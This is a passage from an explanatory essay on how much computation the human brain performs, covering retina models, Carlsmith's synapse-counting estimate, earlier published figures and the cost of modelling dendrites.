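The networks probably do more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. The screen in the salamander experiments refreshed only 30 times a second, so the 40 images in the input contain about a dozen different pictures, and the network could combine much of its first-layer arithmetic. Counting the retina's synapses also gives a lower estimate. Most retinal neurons send continuous signals instead of spikes, so a simple model would update every synapse at every time step. Updating a billion synapses 100 times a second, at two FLOPs each, takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the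 estimate from the salamander network.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), the neuroscientist E. J. Chichilnisky points out that you can approximate a cosine by adding up a very large number of polynomial terms, but using the cosine itself is much simpler. Similarly, a general-purpose network may use many operations to approximate something that a formula closer to the biology would capture with few. Baccus expects that adding some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms could make his network simpler.

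But an adequate model might also need more computation than these networks. Baccus's group hadn't checked whether its network reproduces correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information, and had barely tested it in dim light. Chichilnisky thought the field was not close to reproducing the retina's neural code.

Recent work mostly suggests that smaller models can do well, though not on every measure. Dobek and colleagues rebuilt the salamander network, which had 227,000 to 422,000 parameters depending on the number of cells, and compared it with networks whose units follow differential equations. The differential-equation networks had 47,000 to 60,000 parameters, and their average error was 30 to 68% lower. But they were worse at timing the peaks of activity, and their correlation with the real responses was lower in all three sets of recordings (0.48 against 0.57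 in one, for the better of the two new designs). Fewer parameters don't necessarily mean fewer operations, because the filters in these networks apply the same weights to many parts of the image.

Meister argues that one fairly simple model explains most of what the retina does. Intermediate cells each take a weighted sum of the light in a small area over a short time, and pass on a signal only if the result is large enough. The ganglion cell then adds up these signals. Changing the weights produces very different behaviour. For example, some ganglion cells fire whenever light moves around within their patch, even if the total amount stays the same, because intermediate cells in the brightening areas send signals that those in the darkening areas don't cancel. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* uses an even more compact model, a single layer of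 simple spiking units that connect to one another. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, finds however that two layers often work for still images, but that moving natural scenes seem to need at least three.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex, comparing it with a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, EfficientNet-B2, includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person did on the same test. It needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise.

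The early layers of networks like this contain units that detect edges, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. One study that Carlsmith cites used an image classifier's internal representations to predict how neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex fired, and accounted for about half of the variation that a model could explain.

The hard part is deciding how much of the visual cortex such a network replaces. Carlsmith guesses that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and then guesses what share of the cortex's capacity goes to classifying images. He also guesses how much more computation a network would need to match people, who know more categories and cope better with unfamiliar photographs.

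| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the visual cortex's capacity | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Increase needed to match people | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle case, the hundredfold increase raises the classifier's 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to 10¹². That is the estimate for 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

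Scaling up from the visual cortex by synapses instead of neurons lowers the estimate for the whole brain, whereas it raised the estimate from the retina. The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons but more than four fifths of its synapses. If neurons in the visual cortex have as many synapses as other cortical neurons, the region's share of the brain's synapses is nearly five times its share of the neurons, and the estimates fall by the same factor. They probably fall by less than that, because neurons in the primary visual cortex are unusually tightly packed and may have fewer synapses each.

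This correction is small next to the uncertainty in Carlsmith's guesses, which he says are largely made up. The visual cortex does much more than sort pictures. In mice, their own movements predict activity in the primary visual cortex, and in the monkey study the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. A network that also locates the objects in a picture can use 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", and it's not clear that the question has an answer.

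Other functional estimates are lower. The technologist Eric Drexler took a speech recogniser that uses 10⁹ FLOP/s, assumed that it did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, and got at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. His estimate from machine translation was 10¹³ FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. These figures have the same weakness, because they depend on an assumed share of the brain.

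### How far the retina resembles the rest of the brain

Choosing the retina avoids this problem, since it is a separate organ with a clear job, but it may be a poor sample of the brain. Baccus points out that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs and that signals travel back and forth between cortical regions, whereas a forward-only model works well for the retina. Feedback might make exact spike timing more important, which would be a problem for models that average activity over 10 milliseconds. The retina also seems to change less with experience. Researchers have looked there for sophisticated forms of learning, such as storing images, and haven't found them. If learning takes a lot of computation, a retina-based estimate leaves most of it out.

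Some of these differences don't show that the brain needs more computation per synapse or per gram. A neuron with more inputs, for example, takes more computation to model, but scaling by synapses already accounts for that. Moravec argued that because vision is so important, evolution may have made the retina more computationally dense than average, in which case scaling up from it gives too high a figure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister says that nothing about the retina is particularly simple compared with other circuits, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

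Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. A machine that does the retina's job shows how much computing is enough, but not the minimum needed. He expects human-level AI to use methods that suit silicon and to need less computing than the retina suggests, because the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent a single quantity that a chip can store exactly.

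Scaling up from the retina gives an upper limit only if the machine does everything the retina does and the rest of the brain needs no more computation per unit than the retina. Moravec's 10¹⁴ fails the first condition, because finding edges and motion is only part of what the retina does. The trained networks come much closer to meeting it, so their totals of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s are better candidates for an upper limit. Even a limit of 10²⁰ would rule out the highest published estimates for the brain, which reach 10²⁸ in AI Impacts' list.

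## Carlsmith's 2020 estimate: counting the signals that cross synapses

Most people who have estimated the brain's computing power started from its parts, whereas the retina estimates start from what a piece of nervous tissue does. They counted the signals that pass between neurons and decided how many operations to count for each signal. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and gives it more weight than any other.

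### Estimates from von Neumann to Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann used the neuron as his unit in 1958. He assumed that a nerve cell accepts about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one bit, and that the brain has 10 billion nerve cells, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second. Applying the same rate to the brain's roughly 190 trillion synapses gives 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, about 19,000 times as much. Correcting his neuron count to 86 billion accounts for a factor of nine, and changing the unit from neurons to synapses accounts for a further factor of 2,200.

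Most later authors did change the unit. They multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate (how many spikes a neuron sends per second) and then gave each arriving spike a value in bits or operations. Carlsmith quotes the numbers they used:

| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second | Spikes through synapses per second | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ operations per second |
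| Robert Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ operations per second |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
| Max Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

The published totals differ by a factor of 100,000, but Freitas is responsible for much of that, because he treated each spike as one bit and packed 64 bits into a single operation. The other four totals differ by a factor of 100, and most of that comes from the synapse counts and firing rates, which together make the number of events differ by a factor of 50. Bostrom's choice to count five bits per signal, and to treat each bit as an operation, explains the rest. (The chip designer Carver Mead is hard to place. In 1990 he assumed 10¹⁶ synapses receiving ten spikes a second, which should give 10¹⁷, but published 10¹⁶.)

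The five estimates use different inputs but the same method, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. If a spike through a synapse is the wrong thing to count, all five are wrong. Authors who counted something smaller, or assumed more computation per event, got much higher totals. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions in the dendrites, and reached 10¹⁹. In 2002, Paul Thagard treated proteins as processors and reached 10²¹.

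### Carlsmith's three factors

Processes inside a neuron can affect a person's abilities only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. Carlsmith therefore asks how much computing it takes to reproduce those signals, and leaves out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divides this computing into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all other signalling. Ordinary signalling includes the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it, and the process that determines whether that neuron fires.

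The effect of the spikes takes two multiplications to estimate:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The first factor, the number of synapses, comes from the usual figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Direct counts in the cortex and cerebellum point to the lower end. With 190 trillion synapses, between 1.9 × 10¹³ and 1.9 × 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second, and the estimate becomes about 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

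The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He uses lower rates, mainly because spikes use energy and the brain doesn't seem to have enough for faster firing. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. One estimate suggests that more than 90% of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers could overlook them. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 spikes a second is possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold, but he strongly doubts the 100 that Bostrom used.

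Multiplying two averages also assumes that neurons with many output synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. If the best-connected neurons fire more often than the others, the true number of events would be higher than the product, and if they fire less often, it would be lower.

### What one spike costs

At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse, to add the synaptic weight. A model based on firing rates might need even less. Researchers often compare the graded inputs of artificial networks to firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to express a rate. If it needs five, one multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs) covers all five spikes, which is 0.4 FLOPs per spike.

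The addition has to be precise enough to tell a synapse's possible strengths apart. Some theorists think a synapse may have as few as two, which one bit can represent, while the often-cited measurement of 4.7 bits corresponds to about 26. The receiving neuron's voltage needs slightly more precision. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put its resolution at 6 to 7 bits, or about 100 levels, because noise hides smaller differences. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, enough for both, so Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic is sufficient. On this account, Bostrom was wrong to multiply by five, because a signal that carries five bits still takes only one low-precision addition.

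Real synapses are more complicated than this in at least two ways. First, they release neurotransmitter partly at random. A simulation could imitate this by drawing a random number for each spike, and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought an approximate draw would take little computation. Most network models leave the randomness out. Carlsmith suspects that the brain has unreliable synapses largely because they save resources, since a reliable synapse needs more release sites. But Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in ways that would take more computation to copy.

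The other complication is that a spike's effect is spread over time. The channels it opens take a while to close, so its effect on the receiving neuron builds up and fades. Spikes that arrive close together reinforce each other far more than spikes that arrive far apart, and a model that adds each spike's whole effect at once could get the timing of the receiving neuron's next spike wrong. In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose figures Carlsmith uses for the retina, allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, plus about 10 for learning. At about 50 FLOPs per spike, 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second give 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which Sarpeshkar regarded as a lower bound. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarise this rise and fall fairly easily, or leave it out.

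Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 and leaves room for anything else Carlsmith might have missed. No measurement supports choosing 100 over 30 or 1,000. This is the least well supported of the three factors, and it adds as much to the width of the range as the synapse count and firing rate combined.

### Counting events or counting time steps

The calculation assumes that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead advance in small time steps and update everything at each one. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Even at one FLOP per update, the lowest total equals the top of Carlsmith's range.

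At his firing rates, though, a synapse receives a spike in at most one of every 1,000 steps. In the rest, the computer would add zero. Similarly, many of the values passing through a neural network are zero, and most AI chips multiply them anyway, though some newer designs try to skip them. Carlsmith sees this waste as an engineering problem and thinks it is little evidence of what the brain's work requires.

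Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from the choice between updating synapses at every time step and updating them only when a spike arrives. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used time steps, and estimated that simulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that this seems low by their own method, because 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOPs per synapse per step × 1,000 steps a second is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In 2009, a team that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

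A simulation can safely skip the time steps when no spike arrives, as long as nothing at the synapse changes between spikes. If the synapse's internal chemistry keeps changing in ways that matter, the simulation may have to update it at those steps too.

### Firing decisions can cost as much as synapses

Barak Pearlmutter, one of the researchers Carlsmith interviewed, thought the computation needed for firing decisions would be "in the noise" because there are thousands of times more synapses than neurons. The strongest objection to counting only synapses comes from Carlsmith's own figures. If a neuron decides 1,000 times a second whether to fire, and each of its synapses receives a spike at most once a second, the larger number of decisions offsets the larger number of synapses.

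How much a decision costs depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith takes his operation counts for the two biological models from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, and rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
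| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The rectified linear unit is a simple nonlinearity used in artificial neural networks. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses a set of equations to describe how a neuron's ion channels open and close. Izhikevich's model has only two equations but reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing more and more slowly under a steady input. Carlsmith uses Izhikevich's model as his default and the other two as the ends of his range. A cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, needs 10,000 additions a second to sum its inputs. Izhikevich's model needs 13,000 FLOP/s, which is about the same amount of computation.

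The comparison depends on counting the two things differently. The next table uses 190 trillion synapses at one FLOP per update and 86 billion neurons at 13 FLOPs per update, with one spike a second:

| | Updates only when a spike arrives or leaves | Updates every millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Neurons | 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

In either column, synapses need about 170 times as much computation as neurons. Neurons need more only if you take the synapse figure from the first column and the neuron figure from the second. One reason to combine the columns this way is that a neuron's voltage is always changing, even though each of its synapses is nearly always idle. At one spike a second per synapse, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives about ten spikes every millisecond.

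Carlsmith replies that a model might not need a separate decision at every step. Christiano suggested adding up a neuron's inputs over a longer stretch and then working out all at once the spikes it would have produced. Sarpeshkar appears to have counted a decision only once per spike, at 1,200 FLOPs, which is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the brain would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 1,000 times less than running the same model continuously.

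Updating neurons only when inputs arrive should save the most computation in the cerebellum. A granule cell there has only four or five excitatory inputs, so if each input spikes once a second, the cell receives a spike about every 200 milliseconds. Updating all 69 billion granule cells every millisecond with Izhikevich's model would take 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about four fifths of the computation for all firing decisions. A model whose voltage fades between inputs could skip from one input to the next and avoid nearly all of this. The other 17 billion neurons would still need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the same as the brain's synapses. So neurons and synapses could well need similar amounts of computation, but most of the neurons' share would come from those with many synapses.

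### How simple a neuron model can be

The evidence is mixed on whether 13 FLOPs per millisecond is enough. When researchers injected random currents into neurons in a dish, a model that only adds up its input and compares the total with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the most common type in the cortex) and 82% of those of an interneuron. Another simple model matched 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model, to within two milliseconds. But current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so these tests leave out any processing that dendrites do.

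A better test would use a circuit whose job researchers know. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Hodgkin–Huxley models that leave out each cell's branching shape reproduce these rhythms well. In 2004 a group simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model and found that very different cell and synapse settings produced much the same rhythm. A copy of the circuit therefore doesn't need every setting to be right. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautioned that real animals also change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do.

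With standard numerical methods, large networks of simple neurons sometimes need time steps of a thousandth of a millisecond to synchronise correctly, and steps that short would make Izhikevich's model require 1,000 times more computation. But Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models that recognise handwritten numbers and predict sequences of them, uses steps of one millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that running the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron is more than the brain's abilities require, and he uses its 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his upper figure. That figure could still be far too low if dendrites do a lot of computing.

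### Learning and other signals

Carlsmith adds computation for learning, because a model with fixed weights couldn't learn a new task as a brain can. Some of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of the spines on dendrites disappear over two weeks, and a similar share form. If synapses in the human brain formed and disappeared at the 5% rate, there would be about 8 million changes a second. Even at a million FLOPs each, these would take 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than the bottom of his range. De Schutter noted, however, that networks can rewire themselves within tens of minutes.

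Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more important. Neuroscientists haven't agreed on how the brain makes these changes, so Carlsmith looks at how much computation several possible rules would require.

A Hebbian rule strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and takes about 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for artificial networks, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to an error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so learning roughly doubles the total. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories avoid overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30. When another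 group added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial network, the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

All of these rules adjust synaptic weights, and the simplest do so in response to spikes, so the computation they need grows with the number of spikes through synapses. Carlsmith therefore again allows up to 100 FLOPs per event. Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100. Blake Richards, for example, thought it reasonable to allow about ten times as much for learning as for the signal.

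This could be much too low for two reasons. If the variables that control learning need updating every millisecond, each FLOP per update adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, which considerably outnumber synapses. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little computation, because most of them are slow, imprecise or rare. A nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single package of neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that spreads among many cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each does as much computation as a neuron, they would at most double the total.

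Electrical junctions link neurons directly and pass signals continuously, so a simulation might update them at every step. With steps of one millisecond, about two electrical junctions per neuron would take as much computation as all the brain's chemical synapses if each neuron fired once a second. Carlsmith still leaves them out, mainly because most neuroscientists treat their role in processing information as minor.

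### Reasons the range could be too high

Synaptic signals, firing decisions and learning each have an upper figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total should strictly be 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith doesn't add them because the ranges are so rough. The ranges aren't independent either. He started from one FLOP per event, then checked that a margin of two orders of magnitude would cover the other costs he knew about. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the work, gives the same range as 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, or 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

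Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower total more convincing than those for a higher one. One of them applies the same method to a computer. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

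Synapses might be too small a unit for the brain in the same way. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If the rest of the network's capacity is redundant in the way Meister describes, a computer might need to reproduce only those ten. Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time.

The chip analogy doesn't show whether an estimate for the brain is too high or too low. If a synapse-level model left out something essential, the total would be too low, and no one could tell from the count alone. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulation of a simple microprocessor. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip processed information, even though they could observe and change every part of it.

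### What Carlsmith concluded, and who disagreed

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%, based partly on the physics of the brain's energy use. The 10¹⁵ figure is the midpoint of his range, counting in powers of ten, and is about the peak speed of one H100.

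However, one H100 couldn't hold the weights. At one byte per synapse, 190 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 2,400 of these chips. The estimate also doesn't cover how hard it would be to find the right software.

Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the science is far from settled. He consulted more than 30 experts but didn't try to get a representative sample, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk were more sympathetic than average to low estimates.

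The experts disagreed a good deal. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador believed that very simple spiking models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, doubted that and argued that with so much unknown it is better to plan for the worst case. Jonas thought that computation in dendrites could conceivably multiply the computation needed to model a neuron by anywhere from 10 to 100,000. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees may not be typical either.

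Much of the disagreement comes from experts' starting assumptions. Some accept simple models that have worked unless there is evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the complexity of the cell and want evidence that a simplification leaves out nothing important. Neither side has the evidence it wants, so each expert's answer still depends largely on the initial assumption.

### Higher estimates from the same events

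AI Impacts also counts spikes through synapses but converts them to FLOP/s differently. It uses a benchmark that measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow the links in a large network, and treats each spike through a synapse as one link followed. By this measure the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. The supercomputers in its sample could do about 530 FLOPs for every link they could follow, so a brain with the same ratio would do 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is higher than most of Carlsmith's range because it counts 530 FLOPs per spike through a synapse instead of 1 to 100. The ratio of 530 reflects how engineers design supercomputers, and a synapse may need far fewer FLOPs.

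Ma and Guo (2025) give a much higher estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in small spherical groups of neurons, whose spikes settle into long repeating patterns. They convert this design into FLOP/s in two ways and get maximums of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ and 6.24 × 10¹⁸, both more than 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

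Ma and Guo's first method is close to Carlsmith's. For each spike a neuron sends, it counts one FLOP fewer than the neuron has synapses, because adding n inputs takes n − 1 additions. With 86 billion neurons and 5,000 synapses each, the numbers they use elsewhere in the paper, one spike per neuron comes to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the formula gives 4.3 × 10¹³ to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. At 200 spikes a second, close to the peak in one of their small simulated networks, it gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 86 petaFLOP/s. To reach 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, every neuron would have to fire 4,000 times a second or have many more than 5,000 synapses. The high total comes from the numbers put into the formula, as it did for Bostrom.

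Their second method starts by estimating how many bits the brain's repeating patterns can store. They divide this by the 192 bits that one 64-bit operation reads and writes, then by the time a pattern takes to repeat, which can be inferred from their numbers as 50 milliseconds. The 6.24 × 10¹⁸ figure uses their most aggressive storage estimate, 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. Their conservative estimate, 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, would give about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

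Both storage figures assume that the exact moment of a spike carries information down to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Recording a spike's time within a window of about 12 milliseconds takes 137 bits at that precision, but fewer than four if the brain can only use timing to the nearest millisecond. The owl's hearing, one of the most precise systems Carlsmith mentions, detects timing differences of a little under ten microseconds, and recording a spike's time at that precision would take about ten bits.

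## One pyramidal neuron: what its branching shape adds

Carlsmith's simplest model treats a neuron as a single point where all the inputs add up, so he can allow as little as one operation for each signal that crosses a synapse. But a pyramidal neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses along a branching tree of dendrites, and the branches change the signals on their way to the cell body. If that processing takes enough computation, an estimate based on signals at synapses could be far too low, and the number of neurons could matter more than the number of synapses. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation a firing decision takes.

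### What happens in the branches

A dendrite behaves partly like a leaky cable. Signals shrink and spread out in time as they travel towards the cell body. When two inputs arrive close together, the first raises the local voltage, which reduces the current the second can drive, so their combined effect can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Other mechanisms have the opposite effect. Many excitatory synapses have both AMPA receptors, which let ions in whenever neurotransmitter binds, and NMDA receptors, which also require the voltage around them to be high already. Little current therefore flows through the NMDA receptors of a synapse that is active alone. When several synapses on one stretch of dendrite are active within tens of milliseconds of each other, they raise the voltage for one another, and the branch can produce a large local response called an NMDA spike. Ten inputs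 on one branch can then affect the cell more than ten inputs scattered across the dendritic tree.

Dendrites also have voltage-sensitive channels that produce other kinds of spike, and spikes from the cell body can travel back into the dendrites. In one set of recordings from living animals that Carlsmith cites, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so the dendritic ones are probably useful for something. But many of the other results come from tissue in a dish, and some effects appear only with particular patterns of input.

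One kind of dendritic spike lets a single neuron compute a function that a standard artificial unit can't. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a calcium spike in human cells that is strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is larger. In a computer model of such a cell, a branch responded to either of two inputs but not to both at once, a function called XOR. A standard unit can't do this because it adds up its inputs, so if each input crosses a positive threshold alone, both together cross it by more. But three standard units with nine parameters in total can compute XOR, so a neuron can be more capable than a unit without needing much more computation.

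### A seven-layer network to predict one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. Their target was a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell from layer 5, one of the deeper of the cortex's six layers. The model divides the dendritic tree into more than 600 segments and includes a dozen types of ion channel, and running it means solving thousands of equations.

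The researchers put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment, 1,278 in all, and sent them random spikes at rates that varied over time. They recorded the model's voltage and spikes every millisecond, then trained networks to predict both from the incoming spikes alone.

The researchers first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up 100 inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. But for the pyramidal cell, they couldn't get a good fit from ordinary networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, however deep or wide. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the recent past at every moment. It needed seven layers with 128 channels (separate filters) in each.

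This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random millisecond in which the cell fires higher than a random one in which it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because spikes are rare, 0.9911 is less impressive than it looks. For a cell that fires once a second, about nine of the other 999 milliseconds would on average score higher than the one with the spike, though some of those may be right next to it.

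Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents and left only the AMPA ones, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough, reaching an AUC of 0.9913 and explaining 95.0% of the voltage variation. They also modelled a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with four hidden units could predict the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the four units responded best when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. NMDA receptors on one branch are therefore easy to model, but modelling a whole tree of them took the large network.

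### From one cell to a brain

Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network takes for each millisecond it simulates:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-accumulates

Other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 milliseconds × 128 channels = 3.4 million multiply-accumulates

At two FLOPs each, the total is about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. For 100 billion neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range and equals the combined peak speed of about two million H100s.

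Multiplying by all the brain's neurons makes the total too high, even if the network is right. Most are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only four or five inputs and can't need a network built for 1,278. If only the cortex's 16 billion neurons need one, the total is about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a seventh as much. This estimate still assumes every cortical neuron is as complicated as a layer-5 pyramidal cell.

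In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers had already reached a similar estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and used it to argue that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He compared a neuron with dendritic spikes to a small convolutional network, in which the spikes act like max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest signal in a group. The match with the estimate based on Beniaguev's network is weak confirmation, because both assume that a neuron does the work of a convolutional network. Some of Dettmers's inputs are also doubtful. He lists an average of 25,000 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum, which would give the cerebellum over 1,000 trillion synapses, but he puts the total for the entire brain at 10 trillion.

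ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University brain centre where the researchers work, equates one cortical neuron with around 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". The upper figure matches the network's seven layers of 128 channels, which make 896 units. But the unit count leaves out most of the computation, because the network has about 9 million weights, or 10,000 per unit.

### A tree has fewer joining points than inputs

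Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect dendrites to add much less than this. He credits it to Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Many kinds of dendritic processing amount to adding up a subset of the neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. In a branching tree, each input enters at one place and has only one route to the cell body. Each point where branches join merges at least two routes into one, so a tree with a thousand inputs has at most 999 joining points. If each joining point applies one nonlinear function, the number of functions can't exceed the number of synapses.

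Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function, which is generous for the simple functions in artificial networks. He then compares a point neuron with one whose dendrites form ten subunits of 100 inputs each:

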